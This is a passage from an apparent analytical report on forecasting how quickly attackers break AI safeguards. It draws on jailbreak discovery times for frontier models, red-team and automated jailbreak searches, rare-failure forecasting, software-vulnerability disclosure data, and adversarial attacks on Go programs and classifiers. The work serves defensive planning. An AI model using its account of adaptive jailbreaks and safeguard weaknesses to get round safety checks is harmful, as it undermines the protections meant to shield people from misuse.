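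Unequal skill has a similar effect. The bound describes the average tester, so if the best attackers are ten times as productive, their bound is ten times as high. The rate will also change if someone publishes a technique or builds a better tool. One full success in 3,700 hours of human testing against Anthropic's classifiers puts the 95% upper bound at about one success per 780 hours. That bound didn't predict the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute later used to break them, because it was based only on hours of human testing.

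These errors make a forecast too optimistic, but treating every target as equally vulnerable can make it too pessimistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which Gray Swan, a security company, used prompt injections against AI agents in a range of scenarios. When GPT-6 Astra was attacked 15 times in a scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases. If all the scenarios were equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 45%. If a few scenarios were very weak and the rest unbreakable, it would still be 8.5%. Both cases give the same average after 15 attempts, so a developer needs the results for each scenario to extrapolate.

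### Finding the attacker's bug first

A developer might hope to get round these problems by testing much more than any attacker could. The security researcher Ross Anderson explained in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) why this may not work. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each with a mean time to discovery of a billion hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will then find about one bug a year:

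1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1.

If the defender tests for 10 million hours in the same year, they find about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1%. For an even chance, the defender would need about 690 million hours. The defender needs so much more testing because the attacker can use any bug, while the defender has to find the one the attacker found.

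Real bugs aren't all equally hard to find, and a result about reliability growth (how software becomes more dependable as people test and repair it) covers the general case. Suppose testers find weakness i at a rate of λ_i per hour, and the developer repairs whatever they find. After t hours, weakness i is still there with probability e^(−λ_i t), so the rate at which an equally skilled attacker would find something is

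R(t) = Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i t).

No single weakness adds more than about 0.37/t to this sum. The developer has probably already fixed any weakness that takes much less than t hours to find on average, and those that take much longer add little because attackers rarely find them either. If weaknesses are spread evenly over every level of difficulty, from minutes to centuries, the sum is about K/t, where K is a constant that depends on how many there are. Brady, Anderson and Ball derived this law for large software systems in 1999.

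As a rule of thumb, the law means that a developer has to double its total testing to halve the rate at which attackers find weaknesses, so the first thousand hours help much more than the next thousand. If K is 5, attackers will find a new weakness about every 200 hours of attack in a system that has been tested for 1,000 hours. Testing helps even less in Anderson's example, where every bug is equally obscure and 10 million hours of testing reduce the attacker's rate by only 1%.

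A developer can check how close it is to Anderson's case by having two teams search for weaknesses separately and comparing their lists. Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B finds 15, with 3 in common. Team A found a fifth of what team B found, so if attackers search the way B does, fixing everything on A's list would remove only about a fifth of what they would find. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total, 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

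The evidence on language models is close to Anderson's picture. Over several rounds of testing GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the system. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Before launch, OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

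Still, jailbreaks differ from Anderson's bugs in ways that help the defender. Many jailbreaks probably exploit the same gap, so retraining one classifier may block a whole family of them, including some that nobody has found yet. Anderson also treats the search as random, whereas real attackers and testers start with the obvious ideas, so they should find the same jailbreaks more often. But the overlap can still be small. For browser flaws, Axelrod and Iliev cited a rediscovery rate of 3–5% within three years.

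### The AI Security Institute's jailbreak times

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also includes the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described. The times are for universal jailbreaks of two leading systems for biological misuse.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The ratio is right, but the two times don't measure quite the same thing. The expert found and applied an already public jailbreak on the first system, but had to invent one for the second. For a forecast, the first system's discovery time was zero, because attackers had a working technique on the day it came out. The second system's discovery time was above zero, which is a more important change than the ratio suggests.

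It is hard to tell from one success how far above zero the success rate is. If experts succeed at a constant rate and one of them took 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 to 280 hours. The UK AI Security Institute also notes that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because its answers may be wrong or useless to a novice. It expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

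The improvement also doesn't extend to every system. Davies reported that some recent models took his team about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours, depending on the company. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will resist attack for longer, or that another company's figure applies to its own.

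The newest figures don't clearly continue the rise. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives the corresponding time as "within hours", based on its rounds of testing with the institute in mid-2026. These results concern cyber misuse, while the 10 minutes and 7 hours concerned biology, which companies defend more heavily. The GPT-5.6 testers also had unusual access. So the figures can't show whether safeguards got better or worse between 2025 and 2026, only that a skilled team could still break a leading system in about a day's work.

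There is no comparable time for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, so a developer can't extend the institute's series to the newest models. OpenAI doesn't list a jailbreak test by the institute. It lists four private red-teaming organisations that looked for jailbreaks, and none of them found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to get past its policies and leave the model's abilities largely intact. Their failure to find one may well reflect a stronger system.

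### Adaptive and automated attackers

Effort curves are useful only if the testers search for attacks. A fixed list of known attacks, however long, involves no search and so gives no discovery time. This is why the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* could do so well on fixed lists and so badly once Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to them. Their automated search also failed to break 31% of the cases that human attackers broke. A developer who had run only that search should have treated those cases as censored, but could easily have mistaken them for secure.

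The gap between fixed and adaptive tests persisted in 2026. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked any more, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. Developers have evidently learned to stop known attacks, so a high score on them is now an even weaker predictor of what will happen after release.

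Automation makes far more searching possible. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without one, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added defences. Yet people at the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks of the same model within hours.

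With Astra, by contrast, the four outside organisations, which combined human experts with automated methods, found no qualifying jailbreak, while OpenAI's own automated searches found several new ones that gave help with developing exploits. OpenAI's searches had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. OpenAI then added defences against the new jailbreaks too. In both cases, a developer who relied on only one kind of testing would have missed something important. Hours from different kinds of search shouldn't be added together, because a million hours of one kind may cover attacks that the other kind never tries.

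GPU-hour figures from different tests aren't comparable. OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing of Astra, less than a third of the GPT-5.6 figure, but the Astra test may have been the harder one. The Astra figure counts only the computing used by Astra itself, not by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing.

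Money is a better unit for comparing systems, because it can combine people's time with computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is another censored result. It is a minimum, so the leaderboard's hundredfold gap between the strongest and weakest models is also a minimum. The institute's results show that a skilled team with better access could break GPT-5.6 Sol even though FAR.AI's attacks did not.

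Attackers' tools will also improve while the system is in service. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided doubles roughly every eight months. Nobody knows whether skill at jailbreaking grows at the same pace. If it does, an attacker who works steadily for a year after release will do as much as someone working for 21 months with launch-day tools. That would shorten the forecast less than an error in k or in the number of experts would. A sudden jump would be more dangerous, such as an automated attack succeeding for the first time where people had mostly failed.

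### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. Some rare failures will probably not appear in the test but almost certainly will in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures before seeing one.

Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A model may refuse a prompt a thousand times and still give a harmful answer the next time. They call the probability of getting the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, some prompts have a much higher p than others. The developer can measure p by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

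The forecast concerns the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method converts each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) implies that the highest scores follow a simple pattern, and Jones and colleagues assume that on a graph of ψ against log n they lie close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line means

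−log Q(n) = C · n^(−α),

where the fit determines C and α.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log Q falls by a third each time n grows tenfold. Extending the pattern gives

| Worst prompt in | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
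| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. The developer can then combine the forecast with the expected number of prompts per day to estimate when the first failure will occur.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of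 a line to the highest ones.

A forecast with a margin as wide as a factor of ten can still be useful. If a developer knows that a failure will come after somewhere between three days and ten months, they can at least prepare for it. The method also revealed a risk that testers looking for one reliable jailbreak would miss. Even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability, at least one of many prompts could be likely to work.

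The main difficulty is that the forecast models attackers who don't adapt. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and acknowledged that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. Someone who sees which prompts come closest to working, and writes more like those, will find the most effective prompts much sooner than someone drawing at random. For a developer facing such people, the forecast is best read as a minimum, because attackers can do at least this well without adapting.

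In one set of experiments, a red-teamer with a fixed budget could have a cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, write many prompts or a stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write fewer. In one case, Sonnet's most effective prompts improved faster as it wrote more of them, but ten times as many prompts from Haiku still did better. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore be more dangerous than one with a stronger model if they have the money to generate many more prompts. Forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, not much more than the 54% achieved by always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

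Later work has applied the same statistics to a wider set of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but these prompts also came from a single pool. The test therefore shows how well the method works for a larger number of similar prompts, not for people who change their approach.

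### Checking forecasts against what happened

Jones and colleagues could score their forecasts because they had simulated the release themselves. There seems to be no public case of a developer forecasting when a jailbreak of a general-purpose model would be discovered, releasing the model and then reporting how the forecast turned out. The closest is the UK AI Security Institute's expectation that testers would find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which had no date or probability attached. AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether it came before or after release, so even this vague prediction is hard to score.

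Scoring a forecast of attacks takes only simple arithmetic. Before launch, a developer could record a 20% chance that an outsider will demonstrate a universal jailbreak within 30 days. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The developer would score 0.04 if nobody succeeded and 0.64 if somebody did. One release would prove little, but ten such forecasts should be followed by about two jailbreaks. If there were six, the developer would have good reason to stop trusting its method.

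A forecast of jailbreaks would have to define beforehand what counts as one, because it isn't useful if people disagree about whether it came true. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after the model's launch. The forecast would also have to specify severity, since a forecast about critical jailbreaks could turn out right while people were using milder ones every day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1, for example, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which leaves room for lesser ones.

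Some jailbreaks will also stay secret after someone finds them, so the recorded discovery time is the time until someone disclosed the jailbreak or the developer noticed it. Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks would reveal more of them. Without such payments, a developer who scores its forecasts against public reports will gradually learn to predict public reports rather than attacks, and will underestimate attackers who keep quiet.

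## What earlier security arms races show about speed

A developer can check a red-team forecast against the record of similar systems that opponents have already attacked. The base rates in that record come from real attackers rather than hired ones. But no earlier system is quite like the new one, so the result of the check depends heavily on which case the developer picks. Ordinary software flaws have the longest record.

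### Whether flaws run out

If a program contains a limited stock of flaws, each repair should make the next flaw harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for that pattern in a US government database. He fitted trends to the flaws reported in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and none showed a significant decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they had entered the software, only one of the four groups showed a clear decline. He couldn't rule out that people find flaws at a constant rate for years, in which case searching and patching had made little measurable difference.

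His samples were small, of 39 to 111 flaws per program. For FreeBSD, the best-fitting line fell by about 0.3 flaws per quarter, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so the data were consistent with either a steep decline or no decline.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better data on a single system, OpenBSD. They went through its code history by hand to establish when each flaw had arrived. Of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline took six years to become statistically significant, and half of the reported original flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years. The decline was also slower than Ozment had first estimated from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility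 of Vulnerability Hunting*.

The only model that fitted the OpenBSD data well has the form

rate(t) = λ₀ / (1 + ct),

which over long periods approaches the K/t law for software testing. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 reports per day to 0.024, which makes c about 0.15 per year. On that curve, the next halving would take another 14 years.

Reports don't record how many hours people spent looking for flaws, so the decline in reports might only mean that people lost interest in old code. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla rose and fell with the number of fixes, so the number of flaws counted partly reflects how many people were working on them. But *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and found that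 both became less vulnerable. Loss of interest is a poor explanation for the improvement in Firefox, because it is a valuable target.

OpenBSD isn't typical, though. Ozment and Schechter chose it because its developers cared more than most about security. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* describes a study of many projects that found no general rise or fall, although some projects had strong trends either way. A developer can therefore hope that repairing weaknesses will make its system harder to break, but probably shouldn't count on this happening within a year or two.

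The period just after release can also be misleadingly quiet. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) described a "honeymoon" between a version's release and its first reported flaws, and attributed its length mainly to how well attackers knew the code. A system built from parts attackers already know may have a short honeymoon or none.

### Rediscovery and the disclosure deadline

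Rescorla also asked when a well-meaning person who finds a flaw should report it. Publishing a fix helps attackers, because many users will be slow to install it. Let p be the chance that attackers would eventually have found the flaw themselves. C_pub is the damage they do once the flaw is public, and C_priv is the extra damage they do by using it secretly beforehand. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

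p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, which means C_priv / C_pub > (1 − p)/p.

Secret attacks have to do more damage than public ones if p is 50%, and 19 times as much if p is 5%.

Estimates of p vary a lot. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. That same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15–20% for browsers and other heavily examined software. The time horizon matters at least as much as the choice of estimate. At 5.7% a year, reporting a flaw in software that will be in use for one more year is justified only if secret attacks would do about 17 times as much damage as public ones. Over ten years, p rises to 44% and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

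The developer of a hosted AI model can repair a weakness without publishing the repair. The harm from attackers learning of the weakness through publication (C_pub) is therefore close to zero, so the repair is worthwhile even if attackers would probably never have found the weakness themselves.

These estimates also predate capable AI agents. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. This is one anecdote, but if agents can find a flaw from a rumour, the flaw is much less likely to stay secret once anyone starts discussing a repair.

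A related problem is how long to keep a flaw secret while its vendor prepares a fix. Arora and colleagues modelled a coordinator who sets a deadline for publishing the flaw and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, they found that the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to finish the patch but short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on about 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

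An invented example shows why the best deadline lies between immediate publication and no deadline at all. Suppose a vendor needs 30 days to write a patch, but will take until the deadline if given longer, and will take 180 days if there is no deadline. A secret flaw does 1 unit of damage a day, a public flaw without a patch does 20, and damage stops once the patch is out. Immediate publication then leads to 600 units of damage, a 30-day deadline to 30, a 90-day deadline to 90, and no deadline to 180. If attackers rediscover flaws so easily that a secret one does 15 units of damage a day, the total rises to 450 for the 30-day deadline and 1,350 for the 90-day one. The best deadline is still 30 days, but each extra day given to the vendor now adds 15 times as much damage.

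The example leaves out the damage that real users suffer after a patch is released but before they install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* lists three conditions for a deadline to work: attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users can install the patch before attackers can use it to develop an attack. It argues that AI is weakening all three conditions, and cites work in which the time needed to turn a patch into an attack fell from days or weeks to hours.

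### From publication to attack

Published figures for the speed of real attacks differ widely. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handling off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The negative numbers mean that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* reports that the security company Flashpoint, counting from public disclosure, measured a fall from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, uses a median instead of an average, and its figure fell from 120 days to 80, according to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

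All three measures are falling, so attacks have almost certainly sped up. But a developer who needs a single number could choose −7, 44 or 80 days, depending on whether the count starts at the patch or at publication and whether the result is a mean or a median. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull a mean far below zero.

The full distribution is more useful. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June:

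| Age of the flaw at first known exploitation | Share |
|---|---|
| Published the same day or not yet published | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 32% |
| 1–4 years | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 11% |

The share in the top row was 29% in 2025, so the fastest attacks became relatively less common even as the median fell. Nearly a third of the flaws were over a year old, so a weakness that nobody has used yet may become dangerous much later. Defenders are also slow. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Moody's research described by Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*.

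The table includes only flaws that attackers used. VulnCheck found that these 495 are equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in the same six months, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of the exploited flaws, 39% came under attack within a month of publication, but those flaws are equal to only about 0.5% of all flaws published. The lower figure is the right one for estimating whether attackers will use a particular flaw. It greatly understates the risk for a developer whose safeguard fails if attackers find any one of its weaknesses.

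Although the share has fallen, the number of attacks has grown. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that were attacked in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that exploitation also nearly doubled in Google's data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

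So far, AI seems to have led to many more discoveries of flaws than attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model good at finding flaws, had produced more than 23,000 findings. VulnCheck traced 126 of these to published flaws and only one to a confirmed attack. This is mildly encouraging, but many of the flaws were recent, and the table suggests that attackers may not exploit some of them for years.

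### Spam filters, a malware scanner and Apple's photo matching

Unlike a published software flaw, a weakness in a classifier may have no single faulty line to correct. Spam filters are the longest-running example of a learning system under constant attack, and they have held up well. In 2015, after spammers had been adapting for well over a decade, Google said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam and that its filter sent less than 0.05% of wanted mail to the spam folder.

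Mail providers have advantages that many AI developers lack. A spammer has to send many messages to make money, so the provider soon sees any trick that works, and users label the spam that gets through by pressing a button. Banks have a harder time with payment fraud because they often learn of it only when the customer disputes the payment weeks later. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a language model has no reason to report it.

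Malware scanners are closer to a model with open weights, because customers run them on their own machines, where an attacker can test files in private. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a single modification that made malware look safe to Cylance's machine-learning scanner. It worked on nearly 90% of several hundred malicious files. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and released a fix within days.

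The scanner had been on sale for years by then, and no one knows when its weakness was first found, because criminals who found it would have kept quiet. The researchers needed considerable skill to find the modification, but anyone could then reuse it. CSET warns that when many defenders rely on the same machine-learning tools, this creates new points of attack, and it recommends combining such tools with others that don't use machine learning. A second scanner of a different kind might well have caught the modified files.

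Apple's photo-matching system was attacked even sooner. On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service with a database of known child abuse images. The phone would reduce each photo to a short code, called a hash, designed to stay the same after small changes such as resizing. The hash function was already on phones, and by 18 August a programmer had extracted it and published a way to run it elsewhere. Within hours, someone had produced two different images with the same hash.

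Such collisions might let someone make a harmless picture register as a match. Apple replied that this was not the final version of the function, that a second hash on its servers would check any matches, and that staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. These layers made it much harder to get an innocent person reported, but they didn't stop people with a copy of the function from checking whether an altered image would escape detection.

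Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, but flaws in the hash function were probably not the main reason. Privacy groups and security researchers had objected from the first day that governments could force Apple to search for other material. Apple later said it dropped the system because scanning private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. Both objections would apply even to a perfect hash function. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast people can attack a component they have a copy of, but not of how long the whole system would have lasted, because Apple never deployed it.

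### The Go experiments

Attacks on Go programs provide much better measurements. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could submit any position to its neural network and see the output, but couldn't read the network's internal parameters.

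The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a simple rule about when it could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired version, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a different weakness, capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The attacker won every game when KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. With the passing rule switched off, the figure was 97.3%. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs beat the attacker easily.

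The technique was also easy to share. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others used it against several more Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program, which searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same technique.

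Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly by training new attackers against each. The first was the developer's own defence, with more positions and more training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

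| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

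The attacker that won 91% of its games used an entirely new kind of attack and trained with 6% of the defender's compute. The other attackers all used variants of the ring attack, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. The one that won 81% used less than 5% of the defender's compute, and the one that won 42% used 26%.

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help. In each of the nine rounds, KataGo also learned to beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time. Over those rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. A defender who sees an attack can therefore block it with relatively little computing, but the next attacker needs only a variant. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might succeed by generating far more attacks to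 train on, or by continuing to update while an attacker is learning.

Later work hasn't settled whether they are right. The hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) cut the original ring attacker's success from about 70% to 24%, but that attacker wasn't retrained against the new network, and the earlier defences had also done well against it. KataGo was still training in April 2026 and had released stronger networks, but there seems to be no published test of them against newly trained attackers.

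Go should be easy to defend, since the rules are fixed and each side can only place a stone or pass. But the attackers could play millions of games against a program that never changed, without being banned. Operators who host an AI model and monitor it well can limit attackers to less practice than that.

### Whether both sides run to stay in place

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen used this image in 1973 to explain why long-established groups of species seemed no less likely to die out than new ones. His explanation was that their competitors and predators kept evolving too. The equivalent claim in security is that attackers improve as fast as defenders, so neither gains a lasting advantage.

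*The Oracle's Gambit* models how AI releases affect the race between attackers and defenders. In this race, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. If both sides get the same new AI model at once, both speed up, but the defender still has more to do. The defender gains by getting the model first. The strength of this result depends on how much AI speeds up each step, which the paper estimates using a panel of language models.

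Van Valen's idea predicts almost exactly Rescorla's constant rate of discovery, so the OpenBSD data are a fair test of it, and they support it only in part. People reported 55 flaws in the original code over the first seven release periods and 29 over the last seven. With flaws in newer code included, the totals were 73 and 60, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The old code became safer, but new code brought new flaws. Shi and colleagues likewise found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code, even though both programs improved overall. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months may lose much of what it gained by repairing the last one.

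Attackers can also switch to other methods or places. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that email phishing accounted for only 6% of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, because automated filters had improved. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, rose to 11%. In Britain, chip cards and PINs helped cut card fraud from about £505 million in 2004 to £427 million in 2006. Thieves then turned to phone and internet purchases and to countries without chip readers, and losses reached £610 million in 2008. But defenders eventually gained ground, and by 2010 losses had fallen to about £365 million.

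The yearly number of previously unknown flaws that attackers exploit looks more like a stalemate. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 in 2025, and the total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. These counts include only detected attacks and don't account for growth in the amount of software to attack.

Defenders seem to make lasting gains most often when they remove a whole class of weakness. KataGo's passing rule did this, and the trick it blocked never worked again. Similarly, Google reported that as Android developers wrote more new code in languages that prevent memory errors, the share of Android's flaws caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. By contrast, training KataGo on examples of the ring attack blocked only attacks that resembled the examples. Most repairs to language-model safeguards so far are probably more like this training than like the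 passing rule, because nobody can write down exactly what a harmful conversation looks like.

### Choosing a comparable case

Four things probably explain much of the difference in speed between these cases: what access attackers had, how much they wanted to succeed, the resources each attempt took, and how easily others could reuse a successful attack.

| Case | Access | Incentive | Cost of trying | Reuse | Time to a public break |
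|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's original flaws | Full source code | Moderate | Expert time | Easy once published | Half of reported flaws took at least 2.6 years |
| Spam filters | Sending mail | Steady profit | Low, but the provider sees every attempt | Moderate | Continual small breaks |
| Cylance's scanner | Private copy | Profit or reputation | Low after expert study | Very easy | Years after launch |
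| Apple's hash function | Private copy | Public controversy | Low | Very easy | 13 days after announcement |
| KataGo | Private copy | Low | About 2,200 GPU-days for the ring attack | A skilled player can learn it | About 3 years after release |

How quickly a system is broken depends on more than whether attackers have their own copy. They had private copies of both KataGo and Apple's hash function, but KataGo lasted about three years and the hash function 13 days, probably because more people were trying to break the hash function. KataGo's weakness had always been there, and a team with enough computers found it soon after deciding to look. A developer releasing a much-discussed model should therefore expect a timeline closer to Apple's, at least for any component that attackers can run themselves. For the parts the developer hosts, spam filtering is a better comparison if the developer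 can see attacks and learn from them quickly.

These cases are also a biased sample. People remember Cylance and Apple because the breaks were embarrassing, and researchers rarely publish failed attacks. Nobody has a list of the learned scanners and filters that worked for years without a known break. A developer should start with all the systems of a given kind that it can find, including its own earlier releases, and count those with no known break as censored results.

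It can then combine the base rate with its own test. Suppose the comparable systems, after allowing for differences in access and attention, are worth about as much evidence as 500 hours of attack with one success. The developer's testers then spend 1,000 hours and find nothing. Under a standard model (a gamma distribution for the unknown rate), the chance that attackers find nothing in the next s hours is

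(b / (b + s))^a,

where a is the total number of successes and b the total number of hours. Here a is 1 and b is 1,500, so the chance of surviving another 1,000 hours is 60%. If the comparable systems had instead suffered five breaks in those 500 hours, the same clean test would leave only an 8% chance.

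## How fast and how well a weakness can be repaired

Surviving the first thousand hours of attack is only half of the forecast, because the harm from a break also depends on how long it lasts. If attackers take D days on average to find a new weakness after each repair, and the developer takes R days to close it, the system is intact for a fraction

D / (D + R)

of the time. When D is 20 days, a ten-day repair keeps the system intact 67% of the time and a one-day repair 95%. Making weaknesses ten times harder to find would also give 95%, but under the K/t law that would take ten times as much testing. Faster repair is often the cheaper improvement, provided that the repairs work.

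### Five stages and a drill

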